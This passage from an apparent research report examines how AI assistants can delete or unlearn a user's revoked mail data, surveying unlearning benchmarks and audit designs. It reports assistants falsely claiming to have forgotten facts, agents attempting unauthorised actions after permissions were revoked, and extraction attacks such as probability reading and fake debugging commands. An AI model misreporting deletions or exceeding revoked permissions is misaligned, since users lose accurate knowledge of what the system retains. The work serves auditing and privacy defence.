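Gradient difference has the highest forgetting score but provides almost no privacy. It makes the right answers far less likely than they would be in a retrained model, which reveals that someone tampered with them. SimNPO comes closest to the retrained model but still leaves a clear privacy gap. The ranking also depends on how the researchers combine the scores, and another reasonable formula produced a different ranking.

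Yoon and colleagues point out that some later papers use TOFU without its retrained model and count any failure to answer as forgetting. A provider should check how researchers calculated a high TOFU score before accepting it as evidence of removal.

### How removed data comes back

**Rephrased questions.** Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. *ShadowBench* (2026) also tests indirect associations, which don't depend on the target's name. After unlearning with NPO, Qwen3-8B's overlap with the correct answers to direct questions fell from 0.31 to 0.11, but its accuracy on the indirect test fell only from 100% to 65%. The older Llama-3-8B lost more of the associations, but its accuracy on a control test also fell, from 100% to between 37% and 52% depending on the method.

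*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test to questions that require a model to combine several facts. For example, a model might refuse to name Maya's clinic but still use its location to suggest a train for Tuesday morning.

**Further training.** Providers often continue to train a model after releasing it. Dorna and colleagues tested roughly 400 unlearned models, excluding those that had become much less useful or had clearly failed to forget. They trained each model on the forgotten facts again and compared its progress with that of a model that had never been trained on them. A score of 1 means the unlearned model learned the facts no faster. The score was 0.48 for the wording of the answers, meaning the model new to the facts improved about half as much, and 0.68 on the measure they judged most reliable. Such fast relearning suggests that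 the facts had never been fully removed. Maya's appointment could be relearned this way only if the provider trained on something that contained it, such as another chat that quoted it.

Providers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Earlier research found that this could restore forgotten knowledge. Dorna and colleagues compressed their models to four bits per weight and found that the wording of answers changed little, with a stability score of 0.93. Tests of whether the data had been in the training set were much less stable, scoring 0.48 to 0.61. Compression may therefore be more likely to reveal that a model was trained on Maya's chat than to reveal her appointment.

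**Reading the model's probabilities.** The results most relevant to personal data come from Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two models until they could recite every detail. The researchers then tried to remove a few of these details, using five unlearning methods.

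After one version of gradient ascent, a model produced nonsense when asked for a postcode it had been trained to forget. But the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcode information by choosing the letter or digit the model rated least likely at each position. The training had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, where they were as easy to find as at the top. The same method recovered no postcode information from a model retrained without the postcodes.

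Training the model to say "I don't know" also hid the answers without removing them. It appeared to remove 82% of the birth-year information, but that figure fell to 3% when the researchers restricted the model's answers to possible years. Information was harder to recover after negative preference optimization (NPO), though a wider search still found traces of the postcodes and insurance numbers. Compression alone recovered little of the information.

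The 97% figure comes from only five people's postcodes, with four phrasings of each question, and the researchers scored the postcodes character by character. They also had access to the model's internal probabilities. An ordinary user doesn't have that access, but an employee, a thief with a copy of the weights, or anyone who downloads an openly released model would.

**Damage to related knowledge.** Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, argue that benchmarks neglect harmless questions close to the removed subject. Their new test includes such questions, along with attempts to extract the removed information. If a provider tried to remove Maya's appointment, it would also have to check that the model could still explain what the clinic does and when it opens. In tests by Hu and colleagues, too, settings that made removed information harder to recover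 often made the model much less useful.

These experiments mostly start with small models that researchers deliberately trained to memorize the facts. A large model that saw C1 once may have retained much less, so the experiments don't show how much of Maya's appointment a commercial model would contain. They do show that a model's failure to mention the appointment is poor evidence that it is gone.

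### Whether unlearning can do what people want

Bogen and colleagues raise a more basic objection that better algorithms wouldn't remove. They argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removing the influence of training data and preventing unwanted outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model may still contain Maya's appointment after it stops mentioning it, and retraining the model without C1 may not prevent it from producing that information.

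In their example of the second problem, a provider retrains a model without one person's data but keeps data about similar people. A user then supplies a few details about that person, and the model correctly infers a health condition. Maya could face the same problem if someone gave a retrained model her question about letrozole. Bogen and colleagues also warn that removing or suppressing one thing can unpredictably affect others, and that no change to a model controls what people do with its answers. They doubt unlearning alone will ever deliver full legal compliance.

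Triantafillou and colleagues, who develop these methods, offer the best answer, although they didn't write it as a rebuttal. Triantafillou also co-wrote the earlier paper. They propose calling the removal of specific examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. To remove a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon, a developer has to generalise from some examples to others that nobody has listed. Removing a user's data is untraining, because the provider can list the examples and compare the result with a model retrained without them.

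This answers much of the objection in Maya's case. If the provider kept C1's provenance, it knows exactly which text to remove and doesn't have to decide where a vague concept ends. Training on C1 might have made the model slightly better at summarising appointment emails, but the provider can leave that skill alone if other chats would have taught it anyway. If Maya wants the model never to guess that she is having fertility treatment, she is asking for suppression, which untraining C1 can't guarantee.

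The distinction clarifies the goal but doesn't provide a method for reaching it. Hu and colleagues tested a clear case of untraining, with listed facts and a retrained model for comparison, and the methods still left traces. A provider can reasonably use approximate unlearning to reduce risk, but nobody has yet shown that it can replace retraining for a large language model.

### When memory and weights restore each other

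Maya's assistant has both a model and a memory, and either can restore what was deleted from the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026). If the provider removes the appointment from the weights but leaves M1, the assistant can read about the clinic in M1. If the provider deletes M1 but the weights still contain the appointment, the model may mention it in an answer, which the assistant may then save as a new memory.

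*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested the first possibility with two models and three unlearning methods. Turning memory on improved answers about supposedly forgotten material in five of the six combinations.

Wang and colleagues' method removes information from both the stored memories and the model's weights. It first blocks the unwanted memories and deletes them, along with anything that depends only on them, so that they can't supply the same information during training. It then trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten material as uncertainly as a model with random weights would, while continuing to train it normally on the rest.

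One test tried to make a medical model forget 100 exam questions. Accuracy on those questions fell from 89% to 73%, while accuracy on other test questions rose slightly to 92.5%. The test also measured how well an attacker could tell which questions had been in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

| What they cleaned | Attacker's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 0.621 |
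| Weights only | 0.583 |
| Both | 0.552 |

The results support cleaning both, but exam questions are a poor substitute for personal facts. A good medical model can work out many answers without having seen the question, which may explain why it still got 73% right. It can't work out when Maya visits her clinic that way. Making the model as uncertain as possible also differs from matching a retrained model, which might have given a sensible answer.

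### Models that keep facts in a database

Limited-memory language models avoid much of this difficulty. Their developers train them to look facts up in an external database, so the weights hold mostly language skills. The provider can remove a fact by deleting its database entry.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deleting a fact from a model's database makes the model forget it. They asked the model about each fact with the database intact, then with the fact deleted, and finally with the fact deleted and lookups switched off. A correct answer in the third condition had to come from the weights or a lucky guess.

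Across 12,228 deletions, that happened 0.11% of the time. With lookups on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases using its original database, and in 13.6% using databases the researchers had filled with similar entries. For example, they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States but left one for its seat of government. The model found that entry and answered "Washington, D.C."

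With this design, Maya's data would be in stored records rather than in weights, so the provider could again use provenance and closure. Related entries could still reveal the deleted fact, just as her messages U2 and U3 could support the inference about fertility treatment.

The approach isn't ready to replace the models behind current assistants. Raeesi and Roed tested only one model, tiny by current standards at 382 million parameters, on simple facts about well-known subjects. Even with the database intact, the model gave the exact answer only about 33% to 46% of the time, depending on the database. But a provider can apply the principle to personal data without changing the model's design, by keeping facts about each user in a separate memory store and out of training.

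### What a provider can truthfully promise

A provider has four main choices: exclude connected data from training, delay its use, retrain the model without it, or filter the model's outputs. A fifth, approximate unlearning, guarantees less than its name suggests. The dates in the table are examples.

| Choice | What the provider can say | What would make it untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | "We don't train on your connected mail or on anything the assistant writes from it." | Training on an answer, memory, summary or feedback report that drew on the mail |
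| Delay | "We wait 60 days before training on these chats. If you disconnect before then, we won't use them." | Losing track of which chats are Maya's before the 60 days end |
| Retrain | "Our next model, due in March, won't train on this chat. The current model did, and will stay in use until then." | Training the next model on an old copy of the chat |
| Approximate unlearning | "We've made the model less likely to repeat this information." | Describing the information as deleted |
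| Filter | "We try to stop the assistant from showing this information. The model may still contain it." | Promising that it can never appear |

The provider should exclude mail from training by default. No other choice ensures that it will never have to remove Maya's appointment from a model. The provider loses some realistic examples of people using their mail, but it can train instead on invented mailboxes or on chats from people who have specifically agreed.

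Delaying training is the next best choice, because removing C1 from a dataset is far easier than removing it from a model. A 60-day wait would protect everything the assistant wrote from Maya's mail, since she disconnects after a month, but it would do little for someone who disconnects after a year. The provider also has to be able to find her chats throughout the wait. If it removes her name and account number on the first day to protect her privacy, it may no longer know which chats to drop.

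Retraining is practical if the provider batches requests, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, and leaves the withdrawn chats out of the next model it already planned to train. Users then have to wait for that model. If the provider builds it by further training the old one, it hasn't removed the chats' influence, because the new model starts with weights they have already affected. The provider also can't recall copies of an open model that other people have downloaded.

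Output filters are quick to add, but they leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains the model without the filter can prompt it without restriction. A filter specific to Maya would have to store the secret it blocks, so the provider should use a general filter that stops the model from revealing health details about private individuals unless the user supplied them.

If a model has already been trained on C1, the provider can delete C1 from the training set immediately and use a general filter until a model trained without C1 is ready. The European regulators' opinion leaves open whether the old model contains personal data, so the provider should test whether anyone can extract the appointment from it before deciding how long to keep using that model.

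## What the assistant should say and do afterwards

When Maya disconnects her mail on a settings page, the provider's software can end access within seconds. But the model that writes the next reply has only the information in its context. Unless the software adds a note there about the disconnection, the model will reply as though it could still open her mail.

The software should therefore add a short status note to the open conversation, and to any later one in which Maya asks about her mail or the assistant's memory. The note should give the date she disconnected, how many records the software has blocked or deleted, how many are waiting for her decision, and when deletion will finish. It shouldn't describe what the records contain, because a note reading "clinic visits: blocked" would give the model information it should no longer have.

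### The conversation that is still open

Suppose Maya revokes access during the chat in which the assistant looked up the clinic's email. The context then contains the email's full text and the assistant's answer quoting it. The software should remove the full text before the model writes another reply. Maya won't miss it, since the chat never showed her the full email.

C1 can stay, as it would if she reopened the chat later, but the model should use it only for things Maya asks for, such as answering a question about the appointment or finishing the letter to her employer. It shouldn't save a memory of the appointment, pass it to another tool, or mention it when she moves on to something else. The software can block saving, but the rest depends on the model's judgment, and models don't reliably follow instructions to disregard text in their context. If Maya wants to be sure C1 won't be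 used, the assistant should suggest starting a new chat.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a general rule that the assistant should lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant when it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject. This is sensible in ordinary conversation, but it could cause trouble after a user disconnects an account, so the provider should then reverse the rule for anything that came from that account.

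Maya can't tell by scrolling up what the model still has. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that users may not know which parts the model still has access to.

### Later conversations

In a new conversation, the software should keep M1 (the saved memory of clinic visits) out of the assistant's context. If it fails to do so and Maya asks for a good time to see a dentist, the assistant might steer her away from Tuesday morning without telling her why, even though she has said she is off then.

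Suggesting Tuesday may be worse advice, but it follows from her decision to disconnect. The assistant can reduce the harm by adding that it can't see her appointments.

The assistant could also reveal a revoked fact through a web search. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as location or dietary preferences, to write better search queries. If the assistant used M1 to write a query, a search company could receive information about Maya's clinic even if the reply never mentioned it. The filter therefore has to apply before the model writes anything, including searches and messages to other tools.

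The assistant also shouldn't bring up the subject unprompted. Saying "I no longer take your clinic visits into account" would reveal what Maya wanted it to stop using, and even "I've stopped using some health information" would be unwelcome while she is planning dinner with a colleague beside her. The assistant can mention reconnecting her mail when she asks for something that needs it, but repeating the suggestion after every answer would pressure her.

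The assistant also shouldn't look for another way into the mailbox. If it can operate a browser, it might open Maya's webmail, where she is still signed in, and if it runs on her computer, it might read mail notifications or downloaded messages. Revoking the connector's token wouldn't prevent either, so the assistant has to treat her decision as covering the whole mailbox. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the company added a principle to the Model Spec in September 2025 that an assistant should act only within a scope it has agreed with the user. Maya removed her mail from that scope when she revoked access.

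The assistant can still use a calendar that the user left connected when she revoked access to her email. If she asks about her week, it can mention a clinic appointment it finds there. It should say that the appointment came from the calendar, or she may think it is still reading her email. It shouldn't search the calendar unprompted to replace the notes it has lost.

### Tasks already under way

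T1, the daily task that checks Maya's mail, should stop when she disconnects her mail. The assistant should tell her once that it has stopped, not send an error message every morning. It also shouldn't keep the task going by switching to another source, such as her calendar.

Stopping is harder when the assistant is halfway through a task. Suppose it was changing Maya's train to fit around the appointment and had cancelled her old ticket but not bought a new one. Stopping there would leave her without a ticket, but finishing the change would mean acting on the email. The assistant should pause and tell her: "I cancelled your 8:40 train on Tuesday and haven't booked a replacement. What time do you want to travel?" She can then supply the time herself, and the message doesn't mention the clinic. OpenAI's September 2025 changes, which also cover this situation, tell assistants to disclose irreversible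 actions, keep them to a minimum, and prefer steps they can undo.

The assistant may also have given part of the job to a helper, another AI agent. Suppose a travel helper can read Maya's mail only because the assistant passed on its permission. When she disconnects the assistant, the helper should lose access too. But if she had also connected the helper herself, it should keep its access. Before she disconnects the assistant, a list of who can read her mail would look the same in both cases.

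### Which permissions survive a revocation

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell such cases apart. In its main example, an agent schedules a data export, and the organisation then revokes the permission it had given the agent's manager. The export must not go ahead if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it can if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly.

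The researchers built pairs of cases like this. The two cases in each pair had the same current permissions, later revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model had to get both right to score, so one that always allowed or always refused scored zero.

The researchers first varied what the model could read. Four open-weight models each answered 16 pairs of cases using an extract of at most 256 tokens (a token is roughly a short word) from the history of permissions. Three got no pairs right and the fourth got two. When the researchers added a trusted "allow" or "deny" from the permissions system, every model got 15 or 16 right. GPT-5.6, a more capable commercial model, got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history but none from the extracts, because its extracts were identical for both cases in each pair. An assistant that condenses its history would have the same problem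 if its summary recorded who could read Maya's mail but not who had given them permission.

In a second experiment, two of the open models read the history in eight batches and rewrote their own notes after each one, without knowing which permission the researchers would later revoke. The notes could be up to 1,024 tokens long, enough for a complete list of permissions. The table shows how many of 96 pairs each model then answered correctly.

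| What the model could read | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An exact list of permissions | 94 | 88 |
| The full history | 90 | 86 |
| Its own notes | 57 | 61 |

Poor notes explain only some of the errors. In the cases about expiring permissions, Gemma's notes passed the researchers' checks for 30 of 32 pairs, but the model answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

The last experiment compared two ways of acting on Qwen's decisions. In one run of 128 cases, the system carried out whatever the model proposed. In the other, software first checked each action against a trusted list of permissions. The model attempted eight unauthorised actions in each run. All eight took effect in the first run and none in the second. The check didn't improve the model's judgment, since the model got no pair completely right in either run. A similar check could stop Maya's travel helper from opening her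 mail, but the assistant might still wrongly tell her that the helper had access.

Choi and colleagues also prove that a list of current permissions can't be enough. If *N* agents work under the account's owner, the number of arrangements that look identical now but can differ after a later revocation is at least:

2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

With five agents, there are 2^10, or 1,024, arrangements. Telling them apart takes only ten bits of storage, but later reasoning can't replace that information. In their model, a system that retains half the necessary information will be wrong about a randomly chosen permission at least 11% of the time on average.

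These cases were invented to be easy to confuse, so the scores don't estimate how often a real helper would keep reading someone's mail. They do support having software check permissions. The provider should record where each permission came from, check the record before every access, and give the model the result. If the travel helper still has its own access after Maya disconnects, the assistant should tell her, because she may believe nothing is reading her mail any more.

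### Why honesty is the hard part

Software can enforce most of these limits, but the model still has to describe them. When a user asks it to forget something, the model can easily give an agreeable answer such as "Of course, I've forgotten it," whether or not any record has changed. If the answer is false, the model's context may contain nothing that shows this.

Ohrimenko tested commercial assistants in August 2026 and found that they could claim to have forgotten information without deleting it. She told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, a personal fact and then asked it to forget, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. She made the same request to Microsoft 365 Copilot and also removed the fact from the "Saved memories" list. Copilot said it wouldn't retain the information but later referred to it, because it was still in the chat history.

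Gemini allows users to delete individual prompts, so Ohrimenko tested that control instead. She began by telling Gemini 3.6 Flash to use only information that she had shared in the chat. She then said that she lived in Paris, asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums, and deleted the two exchanges that named the city. Gemini's remaining answers still warned against swimming in the Seine and recommended the Louvre, which was enough to identify the city. When she asked for a paragraph for a job application that included her preferred city, Gemini wrote "my preferred location is Paris".

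The companies acknowledged her reports, but these are single demonstrations and don't show how often assistants make such mistakes. The Copilot example does show that an assistant can make a false promise even when one deletion has worked. An accurate reply would have been "I've removed the saved memory, but this chat still contains the information. You can remove it by deleting the chat."

The provider can prevent many false claims by basing the assistant's wording on what the software has confirmed. The assistant should say "disconnected" once the token has stopped working, "stopped using" once the filter is on, and "deleted" only for records that the software has removed from the places the assistant names. It should avoid "forgotten", which could mean any of these.

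### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish general rules that are relevant to Maya's situation, although neither company wrote them for disconnected accounts. OpenAI lists 18 August 2026 as the date of its latest Model Spec revision, which added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The table uses the October 2025 text and the September 2025 principle on agreed scope. Anthropic's rules are in the constitution for Claude, published in January 2026.

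| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Commits OpenAI to safeguarding people's privacy when they use AI, and restricts sharing private information about individuals | Lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh, and bars it from helping a business violate its users' privacy illegally |
| Honesty about its own actions | The assistant should be open about what it knows and has done, and explicit when it can't carry out an instruction | Claude should basically never lie or create a false impression with technically true statements, and should be open about declining part of a task |
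| User control | Users can override many defaults, and the assistant should stay within the agreed scope | Claude should respect people's decisions about their own affairs, and businesses can restrict it but not turn it against its users |

The honesty rules help Maya more than the privacy rules do. Restrictions on sharing private information mostly protect people from others who ask about them, but Maya is worried about what the assistant itself keeps and uses. The constitution's rule against misleading but technically true statements fits her case particularly well. After she disconnects, "I can't read your mail" would be true, but as an answer to "what do you still know?" it would suggest that M1 and C1 no longer exist.

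The documents also differ in what they let other companies change. The Model Spec makes honesty towards the user a default that developers can explicitly override, within OpenAI's usage policies. The constitution lets a business tell Claude to withhold information, but not to deceive users in ways that harm their interests. Anthropic's rules would therefore give a company less freedom to have its mail assistant tell people "everything is gone" when it isn't.

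Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic accepts Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### Four replies to Maya

The first reply comes in the open chat. Maya has been planning her week with the assistant when she disconnects her mail and asks, "What about Thursday?" This would be a poor reply:

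> Done, I've forgotten everything from your mail. On Thursday you have the call your sister emailed about.

The second sentence proves the first one false. A better reply would be:

> I can't check your mail for Thursday now that you've disconnected it. My earlier answers in this chat still contain details from it, but I won't use them for anything new unless you ask. What do you already have planned?

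The assistant should tell the user about the one place where she might not expect the information to remain, and ask her for what it needs. It should explain this only once.

A few days later, before she has decided what to do with her chats and files, Maya asks, "What do you still know from my mail?" A poor reply would be:

> Nothing. Disconnecting your mail removed it all.

The assistant should instead answer from the provider's records:

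> I've stopped using one note from your mail and will delete it by Friday. One chat and one letter still contain details from your mail, and you can choose whether to keep them. Backups may hold copies of deleted items for up to 30 days. Do you want to see the list?

The model can't give this answer from memory, because the software has kept the note out of its context. It needs a tool that looks up the affected records and returns their number and status. Like the disconnection notice, the reply leaves out the records' contents, but Maya is entitled to see them, so the list should open as soon as she asks. If the provider hasn't tracked every record, the assistant should say that the list may be incomplete.

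Maya then asks, "When's my next appointment?" A poor reply would be:

> You have no upcoming appointments.

The assistant has confused having no access with there being no appointment, and Maya could miss her visit to the clinic. A better reply would be:

> I can't check because I no longer have access to your mail. An earlier chat contains some details from it, but they may be out of date, so you would need to confirm the time in your mailbox. Do you want me to look in that chat?

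The default is to keep C1 out of other conversations until she chooses otherwise, even though giving her the time immediately would be more convenient and she might prefer it. Asking about appointments doesn't amount to that choice, because she may not remember that the chat exists. If she says yes, the assistant can use C1 for this answer without saving a new memory. The clinic may also have moved the appointment since the assistant last read her mail.

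Two months later, Maya reconnects her mail because she wants help finding a receipt. This would be a poor reply:

> Welcome back! I've restarted your daily mail check and remembered your clinic visits.

The provider should have deleted M1 long ago, so this reply would mean either that it had kept the memory or that the assistant had immediately searched her mail to recreate it. A better reply would be:

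> I can read your mail again, including older messages. I haven't restarted your daily check. What would you like me to find?

Reconnecting gives the assistant permission to read the mailbox but doesn't show that Maya wants it to resume her old task. The reply also mentions older messages because she may assume that access covers only new ones. If she had reconnected within the week allowed for undoing the disconnection, the assistant could also have offered to restore its notes, without saying what was in them.

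### Denials, confirmations and emergencies

During the week before the provider deletes M1, the model could truthfully write "I don't know about any clinic visits", because the software keeps M1 out of the model's context. Maya would still have good reason to feel deceived if she later found the note in storage. To her, "I" means the whole service, so the assistant's answer should cover everything the provider holds.

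Suppose Maya's partner opens the assistant on her account and asks whether she is seeing a doctor. The assistant can't say yes without exposing her or no without lying. If it refused only when there was something to hide, the refusal would also give the answer away. It could instead answer every such question by saying that it doesn't discuss health information from disconnected accounts in chat, and that the account holder can review stored records in settings after signing in again. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can decline to reveal which model a product uses, but it shouldn't deny being Claude.

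Because of the fixed reply, Maya has to sign in again to see details about her own health. This small inconvenience seems reasonable, provided that the assistant still tells her that records exist when she asks generally what it knows.

Confirming a deletion can undo it. If Maya asks the assistant to forget her fertility treatment and it replies "I've forgotten that you're having fertility treatment", it has put the information back into the chat, where the memory system could save it again. "I've deleted the note you selected" confirms the deletion without repeating the information. If it isn't clear which note she means, the assistant should open the list of saved notes and let her choose. Her request also contains the information, so the software should keep that message out of memory and offer to delete it.

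The case for an exception is strongest for information that bears on someone's safety. OpenAI says that turning off memory doesn't disable limited uses of context for safety in "rare, high-risk situations", but its memory page doesn't list those situations. A provider could reasonably argue that a user in danger would want the assistant to use whatever information it has.

In most cases, though, the assistant can protect the user without the revoked information. Suppose Maya asks about taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The assistant doesn't need I1, its old inference about fertility treatment, to warn her. As a pharmacist would, it should tell her that the drug is dangerous for anyone who could become pregnant and ask whether that applies to her. If she writes that she can't breathe, it should tell her to call emergency services. Anthropic's constitution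 requires Claude to give basic safety information whenever someone's life is at risk, even if a business has instructed otherwise.

An exception is easier to defend when someone faces immediate danger and can't supply the missing fact, such as a serious drug allergy that the assistant learned about from an email. The provider should explain the exception before users disconnect, limit it to records that it hasn't yet deleted, and tell the user afterwards if the assistant relied on it. The provider shouldn't keep M1 beyond the promised week for emergencies, because almost any health record could be useful in one.

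The danger may also be to someone else. If Maya disconnects just as the assistant is reading a message in which a friend threatens to harm himself, the assistant should still alert her, even though its access has ended. It can say, "A message I was reading when you disconnected looked urgent. Please check your inbox now." If she asks who sent it, the assistant should tell her, because finding the message quickly matters more than keeping a name out of the chat.

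## Testing whether the withdrawal was honoured

A week after disconnecting her mail, Maya might ask the assistant about her clinic and be told it has no record of one. She would get that reply if the provider had deleted M1, but also if the assistant's search had missed the memory, the model had declined to discuss her health, or the assistant had never saved the memory. Zhang and colleagues deal with missed searches by comparing native and residual recovery. To rule out the other two explanations, a tester has to confirm that the assistant could recall the fact before the deletion, and find out how an assistant that had never seen it would answer.

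### Comparing with an agent that never saw the secret

Saleh and colleagues designed AfterDeleteBench, which appeared in October 2026, around the second of these checks. Each trial uses two copies of an agent with the same model, memory software and background records. One copy reads a record containing an invented secret, such as a code, while the other reads a neutral record. The software summarises each copy's records, then deletes the original record but keeps the summary. A questioner who can't see either memory asks both copies for the secret, and only an exact match counts.

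The main result is the difference between the two recovery rates:

ΔRec = Rec(exposed) − Rec(never exposed)

The researchers gave the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 200 invented people and one direct question about each. It produced the deleted secret in 136 cases after exposure and in none without it:

136/200 − 0/200 = 0.680

The 95% interval was 0.615 to 0.745. For another 200 people, with kinds of secret and wording that the researchers had held back, the difference was 0.640. No unexposed agent gave a correct answer, which rules out guessing as an explanation. The agent also recovered nothing when its memory kept only the original records, so the summaries can explain these results.

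The 68% result shows that deleting a source can leave its contents fully usable. It isn't an estimate of how often a commercial assistant would leak, because these summaries copied the records word for word.

Of the 64 secrets that Qwen failed to give in the first set, 50 were split across several records. Splitting a secret may therefore protect it, so the researchers tested this separately with codes made of a region, a word and a number. They told the agent how to combine the parts and varied what remained in memory. Each figure in the table is the ΔRec for 104 pairs of agents, with familiar material first and held-out material second.

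| What remained in memory | Qwen | Mistral | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole code | 0.538 / 0.587 | 1.000 / 0.721 | 0.962 / 0.971 |
| All three parts, stored separately | 0.817 / 0.615 | 0.990 / 0.856 | 0.923 / 0.923 |
| Nothing derived from the deleted record (closure) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Two of the three parts | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The agents rebuilt most of the codes from separate parts, although no full code appeared in their memory. Closure stopped this completely. The zeros in the last row are less reassuring because the agents still gave the correct region in 69 to 104 of the 104 cases. Similarly, a test that checked only for Maya's full appointment would miss a reply that named her clinic but not the time.

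### When a question puts the secret back

An agent that discloses a secret may also save it again. Saleh and colleagues therefore measured whether the agent disclosed the secret, whether it saved the secret back to memory, and whether it recalled the secret in a new session without the earlier conversation.

A filter that refused to save the exact secret blocked every write-back but left disclosure under a scripted series of questions unchanged at 73.5%. The agent also revealed the secret in 68% of fresh sessions, because the summary still contained it. Closure reduced all three measures to zero.

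Write-back made later recall more likely with Qwen. Among 76 agents that had disclosed a secret, 64 gave it again in a fresh session when nothing had been saved, and all 76 did so when the secret had been written back. The other two models showed no consistent effect. But the Qwen result suggests that questioning the same account repeatedly could mislead a tester, because a leak on day 30 might come from a copy that the tester's own question created on day one.

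### How a scoring error hid real disclosures

The benchmark's instructions required models to put the answer in a nested field of a structured response, but the scoring software read only the top level. In the original runs, Mistral and Phi-3 both scored zero.

Saleh and colleagues later repeated the comparison and kept the raw replies. Under the mismatched format, both models again scored zero, but the secret appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's. Once the instructions matched the parser, measured recovery rose to 0.721 and 0.750. The researchers hadn't kept the replies from the original runs, so nobody can tell how many secrets those contained.

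The mismatch could even reverse a result. In one comparison with Qwen, saving the secret appeared to reduce later recall from 72 to 55 of 76 cases, although every raw reply contained the secret.

Refusals can hide stored information too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted codes in chat histories and tried to extract them with direct questions, general questions about the user, and fake debugging commands, the most aggressive of the three attacks. GPT-4o-mini revealed codes when asked ordinary questions but not when given the debugging commands, apparently because it refused them. A tester who tried only those commands would have concluded that no codes were stored.

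### What AfterDeleteBench leaves open

All three models in AfterDeleteBench are small and old by current standards, and a stronger model might combine scattered clues better or refuse more often. The secrets were invented strings in a fixed format, whereas an assistant could reveal Maya's treatment in many ways. The researchers also built the memory system themselves and gave it a complete record of provenance, so closure's perfect score shows that the method works when no link is missing, but real assistants may lack some of those links.

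Saleh and colleagues also had no group of agents that saw the secret and kept the original record, so they can't say how much of the agent's ordinary recall the deletion removed.

Chen and colleagues used realistic summaries, written by a language model. Their canaries were sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", with about 5.6 billion possible codes. With Gemma 3 12B, they extracted 73% of the canaries on average when memory held the user's original messages, and 29% when it held only key facts. With GPT-4o-mini and one-sentence summaries, they extracted 2%.

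Those falls occurred because the summaries had left out most of the codes, not because of deletion. In a smaller test on 50 histories, deleting only the original messages left about 20% of canaries recoverable from key-fact summaries. For Gemma, this was the same rate as with no deletion. Rewriting, removing or redacting the affected summaries brought recovery to zero. A tester who skipped the recall check could easily conclude that a provider had deleted codes that the assistant had never kept.

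### Setting up the accounts

A test of a real product needs several accounts, each with its own mailbox of invented messages. The tester randomly assigns the accounts to four groups.

| Group | Canaries in the mailbox | What the tester does | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | Yes | Disconnects the mail and deletes nothing | Whether access ends, and what the assistant keeps using |
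| Cleaned up | Yes | Disconnects, then deletes every related chat, memory, file and task | Whether deletion works |
| Still connected | Yes | Leaves the mail connected but deletes the canary emails | Whether the questions can find a remembered fact |
| Never exposed | No, neutral emails instead | Disconnects the mail | How often the "right" answer appears by chance |

The third group supplies the comparison that AfterDeleteBench lacks. Because the emails are deleted from its mailboxes, a correct answer has to come from something the assistant kept. The tester should wait before relying on this, because Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that deleting an email may not affect Gemini until days later.

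Each test mailbox should be the only one linked to its assistant account. OpenAI notes that other connected accounts can stay active after a user disconnects one, so a second mailbox holding the same message would spoil the result.

A code is the easiest canary to score, but summaries often omit codes. The tester should also plant details that an assistant is more likely to remember, such as a Tuesday appointment at a clinic with an invented name. They should split one canary between two emails to test whether the assistant can combine the parts.

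Another canary should be a fact that would change the assistant's advice. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used this approach to audit ten AI assistants that run as browser extensions. They revealed that an invented user liked horse riding, then asked for three holiday activities. They chose an unusual interest so that ordinary suggestions wouldn't match it. In their search tests, four of the assistants used what they had learned even in a new browser tab. In a mailbox, the tester could plant a membership confirmation from a falconry club and later ask for weekend ideas.

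The tester should also type a few harmless facts directly into every account, like Maya's message about Tuesday mornings, and check that the assistant still knows them at the end. Counting only leaks would reward an assistant for claiming to know nothing, as one model in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* often did. When the benchmark required a system to store a fact, forget it on request, resist attempts to extract it and keep everything else, no system met the standard for more than 1.5% of requests.

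### Running the test

1. **Use the assistant normally for two weeks.** Ask it to summarise the week's mail, draft a letter and plan a day around an appointment. A connector that fetches on request may never read a canary unless a task calls for it.
2. **Create two tasks.** One should check the mailbox daily, and the other should run whenever an email arrives with a particular word in its subject.
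3. **Confirm recall.** In a new chat, ask about every canary and note which ones the assistant gets right. Its answers create more copies, so delete this chat in the cleaned-up group along with the rest.
4. **Disconnect the mail.** Record the time and save any notice that appears. In the cleaned-up group, follow the provider's published deletion steps exactly.
5. **Send a new email with a fresh canary.** The assistant can't have stored this one earlier, so if it appears in a reply, the assistant still has access.
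6. **Question the accounts** at once, after three days, and after the published deletion period.
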